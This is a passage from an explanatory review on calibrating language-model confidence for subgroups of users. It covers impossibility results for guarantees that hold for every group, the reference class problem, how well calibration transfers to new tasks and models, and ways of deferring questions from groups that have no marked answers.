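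Some of the pattern in the HH-RLHF results may be ordinary overconfidence, which is another reason to treat them with some caution. Confidence there is the probability that people prefer the first reply, so an overconfident model overestimates it when it picks the first reply and underestimates it when it picks the second.

The extra error was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 combinations, and in those 18 the worse region contained 41% of the test answers on average. The method can therefore find broad regions whose errors cancel in the overall figure. The study does not test whether the method can find a group that makes up 1% of users.

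By contrast, all six Qwen3 and Gemma models had almost no extra error on MedMCQA (0.004 at most). The researchers also used the map to correct confidence, moving each score up or down according to the local estimate. Averaged over the models, this reduced calibration error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions. The correction's advantage over isotonic regression in the worse region was largest where errors varied most between inputs. When the error is similar across inputs, one curve for all answers can correct it, and a map adds little.

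An auditor cannot tell who is affected from even a good map. On MMLU-Pro, each region contained a mixture of subjects, so no simple label described it. The method also needs a lot of marked answers (the smallest of the four datasets has about 12,000), and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that it may miss failures on underrepresented groups. If a group is absent from the marked answers, the method cannot find errors that affect it. The map also cannot separate out kidney patients who ask about a dose in the same words as everyone else.

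### Why no method can protect every possible group

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves that, without further assumptions, finite data cannot provide a useful guarantee for every group, including those nobody has thought of. The paper studies prediction intervals, such as a doctor's statement that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. Such statements could hold for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

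Earlier researchers had shown that no useful method can guarantee each individual a 95% chance of a correct interval, because the intervals would have to be infinitely long on average. Barber and colleagues ask only that 95% of intervals be correct within every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude method can achieve this by making the intervals so wide that only 0.5% of them miss. Even if all the misses fall in a single group with a tenth of the patients, 5% of that group's intervals are wrong, which is the most allowed. Surprisingly, no method can do substantially better than this.

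The reason is that each patient appears in the data only once. Suppose a method misses five patients in every hundred. The misses may be random, or some intricate combination of age, symptoms and family history may determine exactly whom the method misses. The data fit both explanations. If the second is true, the five missed patients and five others form a group that makes up a tenth of all patients, and half of that group get a wrong interval. A guarantee without assumptions must hold even then, so the overall miss rate can be no higher than 0.5%.

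The requirement gets stricter as the minimum group size shrinks. If every group with at least 1% of patients is to be protected, no more than 0.05% of all intervals can miss the true value, and standard conformal prediction needs at least 1,999 labeled cases to give a finite interval at that level. As the minimum size approaches zero, a guarantee for every group becomes a guarantee for each person.

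Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a related limit for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is right. Suppose a model gives 10,000 different questions a confidence of 0.80 and gets 8,000 right. Each answer may have had an 80% chance of being right, or the model may always get those 8,000 questions right and the other 2,000 wrong. The results don't distinguish these possibilities, so any interval for an individual case's probability that is valid without assumptions has a minimum length.

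One way around the limit is to assume that similar inputs have similar errors, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do when they average over neighbours. Another is to protect a limited collection of groups, as multicalibration does. For prediction intervals, Barber and colleagues calculate a width for each group and give anyone in several groups the widest of their widths. This works well if the collection is simple compared with the amount of data. If the groups are flexible enough to pick out every possible subset of a set of people about twice the size of the dataset, the crude solution is again essentially the best available.

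### Which group should a person be judged by?

When a person belongs to several groups and the model's accuracy differs between them, someone has to decide which accuracy applies. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports an argument by the philosopher Hájek that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 marked answers, the model was right on 70% of the Swahili questions and 80% of the medical ones. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* quotes the philosopher Reichenbach's rule for choosing between such figures, which is to use the narrowest class that has suitable statistics. For someone with a medical question in Swahili, that class is medical questions in Swahili, where the model's accuracy was 60%. But if too few of those have been marked, the rule doesn't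 determine which of the two larger groups to use, because neither contains the other. Given only the two groups' averages, the accuracy on the 100 questions that belong to both could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

Accurate statistics about a group can also be irrelevant to a particular member. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) recounts how a woman at a Washington club took the historian John Hope Franklin for an attendant because he was Black. Whether he was wearing a uniform or dinner clothes would have been a better guide. Similarly, if a model's errors for a religious minority all concern religious law, the group's low average accuracy is no reason to doubt the model's answer when a member asks about a router. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues more generally that belonging to a group does not by itself make the group's rate a person's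 own probability.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this is not really a problem, because one can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets of interest. That is sound practical advice, but the developer must still decide which sets are of interest. For drug doses, a cautious choice would be to use the lowest accuracy among the person's relevant groups that have enough data, much as Barber and colleagues use the widest interval. More of these people's questions would then go to a pharmacist.

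### Does a correction learned elsewhere carry over?

A correction learned on other data might still help a group that has no marked answers. Most of the evidence is about new tasks, models or languages, and little is about new groups of people.

Results are best when new questions resemble those used in training. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal signals whether it will answer correctly. The probe worked reasonably well on new datasets from the same domain but not consistently in other domains, such as mathematics after training on facts. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found no stable improvement when moving between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

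Some training methods do better. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), confidence learned on mathematics stayed well calibrated on factual questions, but it transferred less reliably to versions of the model whose internal representations had changed more. *CALIBER* (2026) also reports that calibration gains from mathematics carried over to other question sets, but it treats SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a more extreme change that should be interpreted separately.

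A confidence signal trained on one dataset can also be worse than no signal when applied to another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes probes trained on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and applied to HaluEval, a test of made-up content. Their ranking quality was between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the information needed to rank the answers was there. The proposed remedy is to train on several datasets at once. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of internal signal and found that ranking also got worse on new datasets, and worse still on new types of task. The signals that did best on familiar data lost much of their lead.

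A confidence estimator can sometimes rank answers from new models well even though its probabilities are inaccurate. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to read a question and an answer and estimate the chance that the answer is right. It learned from 32,419 answers by seven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Its average ranking quality was 0.81 on thirteen models it had not seen, compared with 0.86 on familiar ones. But its probabilities were far off on the four unseen models for which Hayes and colleagues report recalibration, with an ECE of 0.26. Recalibrating with about 100 marked answers from each new model reduced the ECE to between 0.06 and 0.08.

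More varied training data helped considerably. When Hayes and colleagues trained only on answers from the four strongest models, average ranking quality on unseen models was 0.65. Adding answers from three weaker models raised it to 0.81. All the training data were in English, so the study does not show whether the estimates would be reliable for a question in Yoruba.

Another approach needs questions from the new group but no marked answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, have a model answer each question twice and use agreement between the two answers as a substitute for correctness. They trained one version on some languages and tested it on others, for example training on Romance languages and testing on the rest. ECE was 0.076, compared with 0.135 for raw token-probability confidence. A simpler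 version, which only fits a curve to the token probabilities, raised ECE from 0.101 to 0.140 when they moved it between two mathematics tests.

As Zollo and colleagues point out, learning from agreement can fail when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, as it does for the kidney patients.

### What to do for an absent group

If no correction is available, a system can at least try to detect unfamiliar questions, for example with the atypicality score. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) uses a related check, which plots new tasks on the same map as the training tasks to see whether they fall in a region the training data cover. Increasing the training data from two models and five datasets to three models and ten datasets improved this coverage considerably. Neither check needs marked answers, but both miss people whose questions look ordinary.

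The system can then defer unfamiliar questions by default. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges groups in a tree, from everyone at the top to narrow groups at the bottom. For each group, the method looks for a confidence cut-off that keeps errors among accepted answers below a limit. It tries a question's narrowest group first, then broader ones, and withholds the answer if its confidence meets none of their cut-offs.

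The rule shows how much data a guarantee costs. If all n accepted answers in a group's marked sample are right, one can be 95% sure that the true error rate is below a limit r only when

$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05$$

For a limit of 10%, that takes 29 answers without a mistake, for 5% it takes 59, and for 1% it takes 299. Salem and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 30 marked answers. With five groups in the tree, the method requires more certainty for each so that all the guarantees hold at once, which raises the number for the 10% limit from 29 to 44.

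On a set of science questions, a single cut-off let Qwen3-4B answer 85% of them with 7.0% errors, but the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 11% of trials. With the tree, the model answered 48% with 1.8% errors and never exceeded the limit in 500 trials. The groups in this test were difficulty levels based on the model's own confidence, which are much easier to recognise than a patient's circumstances.

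The tree also protects small groups less well. If a group has too few marked answers to set its own cut-off, the tree uses a broader group's cut-off for its questions. That cut-off's guarantee applies to the average over all the questions that use it, so the average can again hide the small group's errors. To protect a group with no marked answers, a developer would have to block this fallback and send all of the group's questions to a person.

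Few services can do that for long, so the next step is to collect a small marked sample from the group. A hundred answers are enough to estimate an accuracy near 80% to within about 8 points. Hayes and colleagues advise checking such a sample before relying on their estimates in a new setting. If right answers still tend to score higher than wrong ones, the developer can fit a simple correction to the sample. If they do not, the estimator needs further training on answers from that setting. Srey and colleagues found that a new probe became useful with about 128 to 256 marked answers of the right kind and improved only modestly with more. A hospital may need years to collect that many answers for a rare disease.
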